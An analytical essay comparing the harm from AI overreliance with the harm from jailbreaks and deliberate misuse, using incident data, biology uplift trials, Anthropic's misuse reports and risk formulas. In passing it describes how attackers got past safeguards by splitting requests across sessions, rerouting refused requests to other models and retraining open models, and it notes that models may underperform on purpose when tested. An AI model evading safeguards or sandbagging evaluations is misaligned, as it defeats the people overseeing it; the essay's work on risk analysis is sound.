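Let N be the number of recorded incidents of some kind, and r the share of real incidents that get recorded. The real number is then N / r. With subscript m for deliberate misuse and o for overreliance, overreliance is more common in reality if

rₘ / rₒ > Nₘ / Nₒ.

In the older MIT figures, malicious incidents make up 35 percent of the database. Ibrahim and colleagues put overreliance at 11 percent, so the ratio of malicious incidents to overreliance incidents is about 3.2. Overreliance would be more common than misuse if an act of misuse were more than 3.2 times as likely to be recorded as an act of overreliance. If the share of overreliance is really 23 percent, a factor of 1.5 would be enough. For malicious use and improper use in Li's table, the factor would have to be 8.6.

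The two cases that we can check don't support factors of this size. Courts found about 400 new cases of AI-invented material in each of the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the database of court decisions described earlier. Atherton's group for errors in legal and other formal records contains 19 incidents added over three months. The AI Incident Database therefore seems to include at most one in 20 of these court cases.

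The FBI's 22,364 scam complaints average about 5,600 a quarter, while Atherton's group for scams and impersonation contains 27 incidents. That is about one incident for every 200 complaints, so the database appears to omit a larger share of scams than of invented citations. The comparison is rough because one incident can represent a scam with thousands of victims, the database covers the whole world, and some of the FBI's complaints merely mention AI. If nine-tenths of the complaints only mentioned AI, excluding them would make the rates for scams and invented citations about equal.

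Invented citations, however, are an unusually visible kind of overreliance. If overreliance is more common than misuse, the difference must come from cases that nobody counts, such as the woman with the lump. The share of such cases that reaches a database could easily be one in 10,000 or less, but we have no way to measure it.

Overreliance would match the FBI's $893 million if it cost each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States an average of $3.30 a year. To match the Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion, the average would have to be about $23. A single bad purchase on a chatbot's recommendation could cost that much, and hardly anyone would report it. But equal totals would not make the harms equally bad, because the average loss in AI-related investment complaints was about $145,000, which for many people is their retirement savings.

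If overreliance also made up 11 percent of Li's 499 incidents, there would be about 55 cases of it, compared with 19 of adversarial prompting. For jailbreaks alone to match that, about 36 of the 198 malicious incidents, or nearly one in five, would have to involve an unreported jailbreak. That seems high because so many of the malicious incidents were deepfakes, but we can't rule it out from the public reports.

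## How much damage could jailbreaks do that has not yet been seen?

No reported jailbreak has led to an attack that killed large numbers of people. The case for putting jailbreaks first is that one might, with results that could be far worse than anything in the incident records. The evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Criminals and spies already hand much of the work of cyberattacks to commercial AI models. On biological weapons, the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI, though it used models from 2025 and current ones are much better. Jailbreaks also account for only part of the damage that AI could do, because an attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can often use another.

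### Why a quiet record proves little

The harms people fear most are an engineered pandemic and a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids. Either would be rare, but a pandemic could kill millions, most of whom would have had no say in whether anyone used AI. By contrast, someone who trusts a chatbot's tax advice bears most of the cost himself and can stop trusting it. The difference is one of degree, since overreliance also hurts third parties, such as the clients of lawyers who don't check a chatbot's work.

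A short record is weak evidence about how likely rare events are. If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe had been 1 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the chance of four years without one would have been 0.99⁴, or 96 percent. Even at 50 percent a year, it would have been 6 percent. If the risk grows as models improve, the early years are even weaker evidence about later ones.

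Unlike a chatbot's arithmetic errors, attackers also adapt. If a developer weakened a safeguard, criminals would notice and exploit the weakness, so harm could rise quickly from a low level. A low count of attacks may be a sign that safeguards work.

That last argument needs a test. Otherwise it would justify any amount of spending on safeguards, since few attacks would count as evidence that they work and many as evidence that we need more of them. One test is to switch the safeguards off and measure how much a model helps with an attack.

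### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a gene-therapy virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests.

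Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial gave only an imprecise estimate of AI's effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

AI may have helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most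 helpful resource.

AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices didn't get all the help available, as happened with patients and doctors in the medical trials.

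The fourfold gain in on-screen tasks did not appear in the lab, where the top of Hong's interval is well below fourfold. Either eight weeks with the internet was enough to close most of the knowledge gap, or knowledge was not what held people back.

A small gain could still matter if success would be catastrophic. Let n be the number of serious attempts a year, s the chance that one succeeds without AI, u the factor by which AI multiplies that chance, and D the deaths from a success. The extra deaths expected each year are

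n × s × (u − 1) × D.

With ten attempts a year, a one-in-10,000 chance of success, a million deaths from each success and a u of 1.4, AI would add 400 expected deaths a year. If the chance of success were one in a million, AI would add four deaths a year. Uplift trials estimate only u. Nobody has a good estimate of n or s, and AI might also raise n by encouraging people to try.

### Newer models, smaller trials

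Older biosecurity trials mostly found that AI gave people little advantage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet. It also describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which attack plans written with AI were no more viable than plans written without it.

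By 2025 the results were less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites Anthropic's test of its Claude 4 models, in which versions without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift from the stronger model, Opus 4, as 2.53 times. The international report describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed and recommends larger studies. The trials by Hong and Zhang, published the same month, also had mixed results.

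The tests of newer models are small. In June 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, used a version with its safeguards removed to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and the least on acquiring and producing the agent. Stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. The teams judged the uplift themselves, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no AI.

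A second exercise had a harmless goal, protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three generalist biologists and three specialists each worked with an AI expert. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that plans like theirs would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams, which would happen one time in five if all six teams were equally good. The result is therefore poor evidence that generalists do better, but it is striking that the specialists showed no advantage.

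Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from known weapons as low but not negligible with its safeguards in place. In September it reached the same two judgments about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

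OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards to some of their 2025 models. According to the international report, OpenAI called its safeguards a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence of danger. These decisions reflect risks the companies couldn't rule out and aren't estimates of how likely an attack is.

Outsiders can't easily check the companies' work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that Anthropic's expert trials follow no common standard and that nobody else can replicate them. It adds that a model may do worse on purpose if it detects that it is being tested, which would make uplift look too low.

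### What attackers got from a commercial assistant

For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from what attackers have already done. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

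Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second. The rating adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

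Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the worst cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A Russian-speaking espionage group had AI rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

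In these cases the model mostly added speed and labour. Anthropic argues that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. That may be right, but it is the company's own judgment, made without a comparison group, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. The international report finds strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in attacks, but says it is uncertain whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe. Better detection could account for part of any recorded increase.

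The model contributed less to physical weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and hid its purpose by splitting the work across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong.

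Anthropic also describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. One scientist was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers limited this researcher to two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

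Some of this misuse did not involve jailbreaking. A Chinese company used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users. The company's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, so Claude complied in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable, and the report doesn't show how many depended on defeating a safeguard.

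### Attackers who can use another model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor its use or ban a user. People can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that this retraining is fairly easy with current models and that uncensored versions of popular ones are already widely available.

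Some open-weight models do refuse most harmful requests as released. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model refused or steered away from 88.9 percent of them, which it describes as the highest rate among comparable open models. The model still failed to do so for about one harmful request in nine, and the figure doesn't measure how it would behave after someone had retrained it.

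A safeguard on one model does less good when attackers can use another. Suppose a jailbroken commercial model would triple an attacker's chance of success and the best open model would double it. Stopping every jailbreak would then remove only half the risk that AI adds. Attackers do switch models. One platform that resold Claude access to virologists automatically switched to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

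This weakens but doesn't defeat the case for putting jailbreaks first, because the best open models are usually behind the best closed ones. Rescorla estimates that the leading Chinese models, which include the best open ones, have historically lagged by about six months to a year, though some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. A safeguard on a new commercial model therefore gives people time to prepare. A software company can fix many security flaws in six months if it gets the new model first. Six months is much less useful for preparing for a pandemic, if that means building vaccine factories or improving ventilation in public buildings.

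Open models also offer a rough test of whether safeguards have been preventing a catastrophe. People have had uncensored models for some time and no known catastrophe has followed, so the safeguards on commercial models of similar ability were probably not the only thing preventing one. But the record is as short for open models as for any others, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if the newest commercial models lost their safeguards.

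### Casual and skilled users

Rescorla considers safeguards on commercial models "modestly effective" and thinks stopping sophisticated users is impractical. In published tests, testers still find ways past the safeguards of leading models. In Zhang's trial, 89.6 percent of the novice participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

Stopping casual users is still worthwhile if the main danger is that AI will make unskilled people capable of mass murder. Hong's results suggest that most of those people would have failed in the laboratory anyway, at least with the models of 2025. Experts can make better use of the answers, but they also have more ways to get them. Safeguards should therefore make the most difference to people in between, such as a biology graduate with laboratory access who needs help with a few difficult steps but doesn't know how to set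 up a large open model.

Nobody knows how many such people want to cause a catastrophe. The group may grow as models improve, because people with less training could succeed with better advice. But skilled users also benefit, and in Anthropic's chemistry tests, people with more expertise got more out of the model. Safeguards may be least likely to stop the people who gain most from a jailbreak.

### From an answer to an attack

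A plan from a chatbot, like those federal investigators obtained, is a long way from a working biological weapon. Someone still has to get the materials, make the agent and release it without being caught or killed. Rescorla concludes that defence will have to happen largely in the physical world, for example by restricting ingredients and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, if any, so some of the money now spent on preventing jailbreaks could be better spent on them.

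Automation might eventually replace some of the manual skill that Hong's participants lacked. According to the international report, AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment.

The distance from advice to harm is much shorter for cyberattacks, because an AI agent can carry out the steps it recommends. According to the international report in February 2026, nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, partly because models lost track during long operations. By September, AI was carrying out or coordinating the work in most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen.

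The same abilities help defenders. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that an Anthropic model had found 271 security flaws in the Firefox browser. He still thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because they can find flaws faster than many organisations can fix them.

Most of the damage in Anthropic's hacking cases was theft and extortion, which is serious but well short of a catastrophe. Intruders at one energy company claimed they could control the current through customers' home electric-car chargers. Anthropic does not report that they did so, or that anyone confirmed they could.

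## Which plausibly causes more harm in total?

Overreliance plausibly causes more everyday harm than jailbreaks, but probably less than all deliberate misuse of AI. Even a remote risk of catastrophe could put jailbreaks ahead of overreliance. All of these rankings are uncertain because nobody has measured the inputs that matter most.

### A formula for each kind of harm

We can begin with consequential answers, meaning answers that could cost somebody something if they were wrong and the user acted on them. The gross harm from overreliance in a year is

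A × w × a × x × c,

where A is the number of consequential answers, w the share that are wrong, a the share of wrong answers that people accept, x the share of accepted errors that cause a loss, and c the average loss. To get the net harm, we subtract the losses that correct answers prevent.

Models of misuse have a similar structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) counts attackers and attacks per attacker separately, and breaks each attack into steps that must all succeed.

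A jailbreak adds one more step, since the attempt to get past the safeguard may fail. The harm from jailbreaks in a year is

n × j × v × D + q × C.

Here n is the number of attempts to jailbreak an assistant in order to do harm, and j is the share that work. The uplift, v, is how much a working jailbreak raises the chance that the crime succeeds, and D is the loss from a successful crime. In the last term, q is how much jailbreaks raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and C is the loss from one.

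### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people each get 100 consequential answers a year, and 5 percent of the answers are wrong. That makes five billion wrong answers. If people accept half of them, and 1 percent of the accepted errors cost $50 each, the 25 million losses total $1.25 billion a year, or $1.25 per user.

Suppose criminals attempt a million jailbreaks a year and half of them work. If each working jailbreak raises the chance of a successful crime by two percentage points, jailbreaks cause 10,000 extra crimes a year. At $10,000 each, those crimes cost $100 million, less than a tenth of the total for overreliance.

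A catastrophe could reverse this. If one would cost $1 trillion, jailbreaks match the harm from overreliance when

q = $1.25 billion / $1 trillion = 0.125 percent a year.

That is one catastrophe every 800 years on average. (Including the $100 million from ordinary crimes lowers the break-even chance to 0.115 percent.) The few years since ChatGPT's release are far too short a record to show whether the real chance is higher or lower.

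### Which inputs decide the ranking?

Each formula multiplies its inputs, so making any one of them ten times larger makes the product ten times larger. The inputs that could be wrong by that much therefore decide the ranking. The ranges below combine earlier evidence with guesses. Where there is no evidence, they run from a tenth of the assumed value to ten times it.

| Input | Assumed value | Plausible range | Yearly harm if only this input changes |
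|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 1 to 2 billion | $1.25 to $2.5 billion |
| Consequential answers per user | 100 | 10 to 1,000 (no evidence) | $0.125 to $12.5 billion |
| Share wrong | 5% | 2% to 50% | $0.5 to $12.5 billion |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 50% | 35% to 80% | $0.9 to $2 billion |
| Share of accepted errors that cause a loss | 1% | 0.1% to 10% (no evidence) | $0.125 to $12.5 billion |
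| Average loss | $50 | $5 to $500 (no evidence) | $0.125 to $12.5 billion |
| Added yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.125% | 0.0125% to 1.25% (no direct evidence) | $0.125 to $12.5 billion |
| Cost of catastrophe | $1 trillion | $0.1 to $10 trillion | $0.125 to $12.5 billion |

More users couldn't raise the total tenfold, since that would take ten billion people, which is more than the world's population. The acceptance rate of 50 percent can at most double, and it could overstate the harm because some people would have made the same mistake without the AI. In the pooled trials of clinical software, wrong advice changed about 12 decisions in 100. Using 12 percent instead would cut the total to $300 million.

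The error rate has more room to rise, but the 50 percent figure comes from a test of chatbots on health questions, and newer models probably do better. The lower end of the error rate's range comes from the best current models on easy questions.

The other three inputs for overreliance are guesses. If all three are ten times too high, overreliance costs $1.25 million a year, and if all three are ten times too low, it costs $1.25 trillion. Both extremes look wrong, but there is still a wide range between them. A few hundred lawyers paying fines of a few thousand dollars each would nearly account for the lower total. The higher total would mean an average loss of $1,250 per user every year, which people would surely have noticed.

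The average loss is especially hard to guess because a few rare, large losses can account for most of it. Suppose one accepted error in a million costs $1 million, perhaps because someone ignores the early signs of a treatable cancer. The resulting 2,500 cases would add $2.5 billion, twice the original total. A survey of 10,000 users about their mistakes in the past year would almost certainly include none of these cases.

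Estimates of misuse have the same weakness. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. When the researchers had a language model play the experts, its estimates of the increase in total risk were lower, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

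### What forecasters think about catastrophe

The best available estimates of q come from forecasts about biological attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that one person or a very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. It groups people by training and estimates how many could make a virus without getting caught, what share of them would try in a given year, and how often a release would start an epidemic.

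In the model, such an epidemic has a 0.15 percent chance of happening each year with little or no AI help. Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and helps them plan an attack. This raises the chance to about 1 percent a year and the central estimate of deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If preventing a death is worth $8.75 million, a US government figure, the 12,000 extra deaths cost about $105 billion a year.

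That is 84 times the total for overreliance in the worked example, so jailbreaks would match overreliance if they caused only 1.2 percent of the larger total.

However, the scenario may not be true of current models. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no gain of that size, although models have improved since. The estimate also assumes that developers take no further precautions. Jailbreaks account for at most the part of the risk that comes from bypassing safeguards to get help that an attacker couldn't get from an open model.

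Other forecasts are lower. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) reviewed Righetti's model, and their median estimates rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. They had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their estimates are not independent support. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 other experts and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI acquired several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase would mean 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, worth $10.5 billion. Jailbreaks would then need to cause 12 percent of the added risk to match overreliance in the example.

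Risk rises less than proportionally with uplift. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a follow-up survey of forecasters after the laboratory trial. They expected an outbreak to be only twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful. Most of them also slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028 after seeing the original results. In Righetti's scenario, AI makes about eleven times as many people capable of an attack, but the risk rises only sevenfold because many of the newly capable people have less training and are less likely to try.

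Past experience suggests that ability is not the main constraint on biological attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet such attacks are extremely rare. This is a good reason to doubt that attacks would become common if more people could carry them out, but it is weaker evidence against an annual risk as low as one in several hundred.

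### Why the middle estimate is too low

Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulated results, but the expected total is the mean. The 90 percent range runs from about 1,000 to 305,000 deaths, and the very high results pull the mean well above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities that depend on many multiplied factors, the mean is about 80,000 deaths. The same correction raises the estimate without AI from 2,000 to about 9,000. The difference between the two estimates is then worth over $600 billion a year instead of $105 billion.

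A fair comparison has to apply this correction to overreliance too. Suppose each of the three guessed inputs to the overreliance estimate has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of ten of its assumed value, and the inputs vary independently. Under the same type of distribution, the mean is about 19 times the median, so the expected harm from overreliance is about $24 billion a year instead of $1.25 billion. Jailbreaks would have to cause nearly 4 percent of Righetti's added risk to match that, up from 1.2 percent.

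These corrected figures depend heavily on extreme values that nobody can check. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses a simple insurance model in which harmful events occur at random and cause losses of random size. The expected yearly loss is the average number of events times the average loss. An insurer can estimate both for house fires from past claims, but there are no past claims for AI catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* argues that analysts must therefore start by identifying what could happen. Their estimate will leave out any disaster that nobody thinks of, and may give a lot of weight to one that is vivid but impossible.

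### Deaths and lost skills

A fair comparison that counts deaths from a pandemic should also count deaths from overreliance, not just financial losses. If each death is valued at $8.75 million, 143 deaths a year would equal all the financial losses in the worked example. Overreliance would have to kill about one in 83,000 users each year to match the 12,000 extra deaths in Righetti's scenario.

We can't use mortality statistics to rule out 12,000 deaths from overreliance, because that would be about one in 5,000 deaths worldwide. Assistants also persuade some people to see a doctor in time, so they could prevent more deaths than they cause.

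Using one dollar value for every death also has problems. The $8.75 million figure is meant for weighing the costs and benefits of public projects in the United States. At that rate, a pandemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $22 trillion, even before counting closed schools and lost work. If the worked example used a catastrophe of that size, the break-even chance for jailbreaks would fall from one in 800 a year to about one in 17,500.

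The harm from lost skills is harder to estimate, and losing a skill isn't always a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as disempowering, because the person can still perceive the world accurately and act on their own values. We could estimate the harm by multiplying the chance that the aid will be unavailable by the damage that would follow. The result might be close to zero for a sailor with a backup GPS, but it could be large for a hospital whose doctors could no longer read scans if the software failed. This method leaves out the value people place on being able to do something themselves.

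### Who gets hurt?

Some people think that harm to bystanders should count for more than harm to users, who chose to use the assistant. Li and colleagues found that the most frequent contributor to recorded harm was malicious or undisclosed use for people who hadn't used the AI, and hallucination for users. They argue that accountability is weaker because users get most of the benefits of generative AI while other people bear most of the recorded harm. They add that gradual harms, such as the loss of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users.

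Overreliance can hurt bystanders badly too. Hoffmann describes how the British government cancelled thousands of immigrants' visas because of flawed software meant to detect cheating on an English test. The software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious, yet reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and officials began deportations. The software was not an AI assistant, but reviewers could defer to an assistant in the same way.

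Counting a bystander's loss as three times as bad as a user's could at most triple the harm from jailbreaks relative to overreliance. That could decide the ranking if the two totals were close, but three of the inputs to the overreliance estimate could each be off by a factor of ten. How much bystanders count decides the ranking only for people who give almost no weight to users' own losses.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

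The formula for overreliance treats errors as separate events, but many people use the same model and may get the same wrong answer. Shared errors don't change the expected number of errors. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of closing for a day because staff followed bad advice from an AI. If the errors are independent, about one hospital closes each year. If all the hospitals use the same model and always fail together, they all close about once every 1,000 years, which still averages one closure a year.

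When one hospital closes, ambulances can take patients to the next one. But when all 1,000 close at once, there is nowhere to go, and far more than 1,000 times as many people may die. The estimate for overreliance therefore needs its own catastrophe term, equal to the yearly chance of a large shared failure times its cost. If such a failure would also cost $1 trillion, each 0.125 percent of yearly probability would add $1.25 billion to the yearly harm from overreliance.

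Nobody seems to have estimated that probability. To cause a catastrophe, a shared failure would have to affect many places before anyone noticed it. Users of the same assistant ask different questions and can compare its answers, which should make that less likely. An engineered virus would spread without any further mistakes. It therefore seems reasonable to give jailbreaks the larger catastrophe term, but to include one for overreliance too.

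### Gross or net harm?

Subtracting the benefits of correct answers would almost certainly turn the overreliance total from a harm into a benefit. In the worked example, 95 billion of the 100 billion consequential answers are correct. If each correct answer prevents an average of only 1.3 cents of loss, the benefits cancel the $1.25 billion of harm.

This is the right calculation for deciding whether people should use AI assistants at all. It doesn't show that overreliance is harmless, since people could catch more of the wrong answers and still benefit from the correct ones. How much effort the problem deserves depends on how much harm people could avoid at a reasonable cost, which is less than the gross harm. If users spent five seconds checking each of the 100 billion answers, their time would cost about $1.4 billion at $10 an hour. That is more than the errors cost, so only selective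 checking would be worthwhile.

The same choice arises for misuse. The abilities that help criminals find security flaws also help companies fix them, so a net figure would subtract the attacks that AI prevents. Comparing the gross harm from one problem with the net harm from the other would bias the ranking. One way to avoid this is to compare the harm that better safeguards would prevent with the harm that better checking would prevent, provided that both figures also subtract the useful work that the remedy hinders.

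### Three comparisons, three rankings

Leaving out catastrophes, overreliance plausibly does more harm than jailbreaks alone. Few recorded incidents involve jailbreaks, and many crimes that use AI don't need one. But this is far from certain, because it depends on guesses about both problems.

If we count *all deliberate misuse*, not just jailbreaks, misuse probably causes more harm than overreliance. Overreliance would have to cost $3.30 per American adult to match the FBI's figure for AI-related losses, and the cost in the worked example is only $1.25 per person. But if criminals would have taken four-fifths of that money without AI, $1.25 per person would exceed the losses that AI added.

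Worldwide estimates suggest more clearly that misuse causes more harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adopts an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI-related crime made up 4.3 percent of losses in the FBI's data. The same share of $500 billion would be about $21 billion, and a fifth of that would be about $4 billion. These figures are rough, partly because the $500 billion includes spending on security.

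The paper's own model implies a much larger figure for public access to an AI as capable at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require reducing attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what ordinary public access allows, so ordinary access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. For overreliance to match that, accepted errors would have to cost an average of $27 each, compared with 50 cents in the worked example.

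The $67 billion figure is an estimate based on inputs that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes as illustrative and recommends replacing with better data. The figure also affects the first comparison, because jailbreaks would cause more harm than overreliance if they were responsible for just 2 percent of the $67 billion. If the $4 billion estimate is closer to the truth, they would need to be responsible for 29 percent of that total.

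For catastrophic risk, jailbreaks probably rank above overreliance if Righetti's scenario is roughly right, because they would need to account for only a few percent of the added risk. If AI gives terrorists little practical help, or open models offer them nearly as much, jailbreaks add very little risk and the everyday harm from overreliance could be greater. People disagree about what models can do and who would use them, and more laboratory trials could narrow the first disagreement.

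### Should we add these harms together at all?

Some people would reject the calculation because they don't think many small losses can add up to a great one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Fallen equipment is giving him painful shocks, and his colleagues can't free him without interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon argues that they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

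By the same reasoning, 25 million losses of $50 could not outweigh even one death from an attack. The ranking would then depend on the number of deaths and other grave harms. Overreliance would still count, since a death caused by bad medical advice is as serious as one caused by a terrorist. Jailbreaks would probably rank higher than in the worked example, but nobody has counted the deaths from overreliance.

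Defenders of adding up small harms reply that people routinely trade lives for small benefits. A country that raises its speed limit accepts some more deaths so that millions of drivers can save a few minutes. Critics can answer that those drivers both get the benefit and run the risk, whereas a pandemic could kill people who have never used a chatbot. But this answer covers only some cases, because pedestrians also die in traffic and some victims of overreliance never chose to use AI.

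Someone may also object that it is worse for a company to help a murderer than to sell a product that makes mistakes, even if both lead to the same number of deaths. That could be a good reason for the company to stop jailbreaks first, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks cause more harm.

Another practical objection is that multiplying a tiny, guessed probability by an enormous harm can produce almost any answer, depending on the guess. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario runs from 0.15 percent to about 13 percent. A cautious official who accepted only rankings that hold across the whole range couldn't rank overreliance against catastrophic risk.

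An AI company has to decide how much of its safety budget to spend on overreliance and how much on jailbreaks. It could avoid putting a price on lives by adopting a rule, such as preventing as many deaths as possible before spending anything to prevent financial losses. But it would still need to estimate how many deaths each problem causes.

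## Does overreliance get less attention than it deserves?

Technical AI safety researchers and the leading AI developers, who design and test the assistants, pay much less attention to overreliance than to jailbreaks, and probably less than it deserves. Psychologists and medical researchers, by contrast, were studying overreliance long before chatbots existed, and some lawmakers have taken it up too.

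### Counting safety papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about safety as leading developers define it, which covers misuse, loss of control and similar dangers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, was the main subject of 422 safety papers. About 467 of the safety papers (21.4 percent) included attacks of some kind, and about 24 (1.1 percent) included studies of people.

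These figures don't directly count research on overreliance. Silva's lists of safety and ethics topics have no category for it, and the ten conferences don't include the main ones on human-computer interaction, where much of this research appears. Some of the 24 human studies may also be about misuse. But the same conferences accept studies of people, which appeared in 10.5 percent of the ethics papers.

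*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) looked more directly for research on harm to users' minds. It searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from major AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition or mental health, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety in general. None of the ten was about deskilling.

The search probably missed some papers, because its published keywords include "over-reliance" but not "overreliance", "automation bias" or "sycophancy". Even if it missed nine papers in ten, the true number would be about 100, or a twentieth of the safety total.

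### Wrong answers get plenty of attention

Severe misuse, however, is the neglected problem if we judge by benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on AI models. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by the risk they test for. More than half (104,640) tested for hallucination, while 0.8 percent concerned cyberattacks and 1.7 percent concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

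The number of questions is a poor measure of effort, because trivia questions are easy to write, while a good question about making a pathogen takes an expert. Still, the count includes work we could overlook if we considered only the conference papers. Hallucination tests help developers reduce wrong answers, which reduces the harm from overreliance even if users never check anything, but they don't measure how many of the remaining wrong answers people accept.

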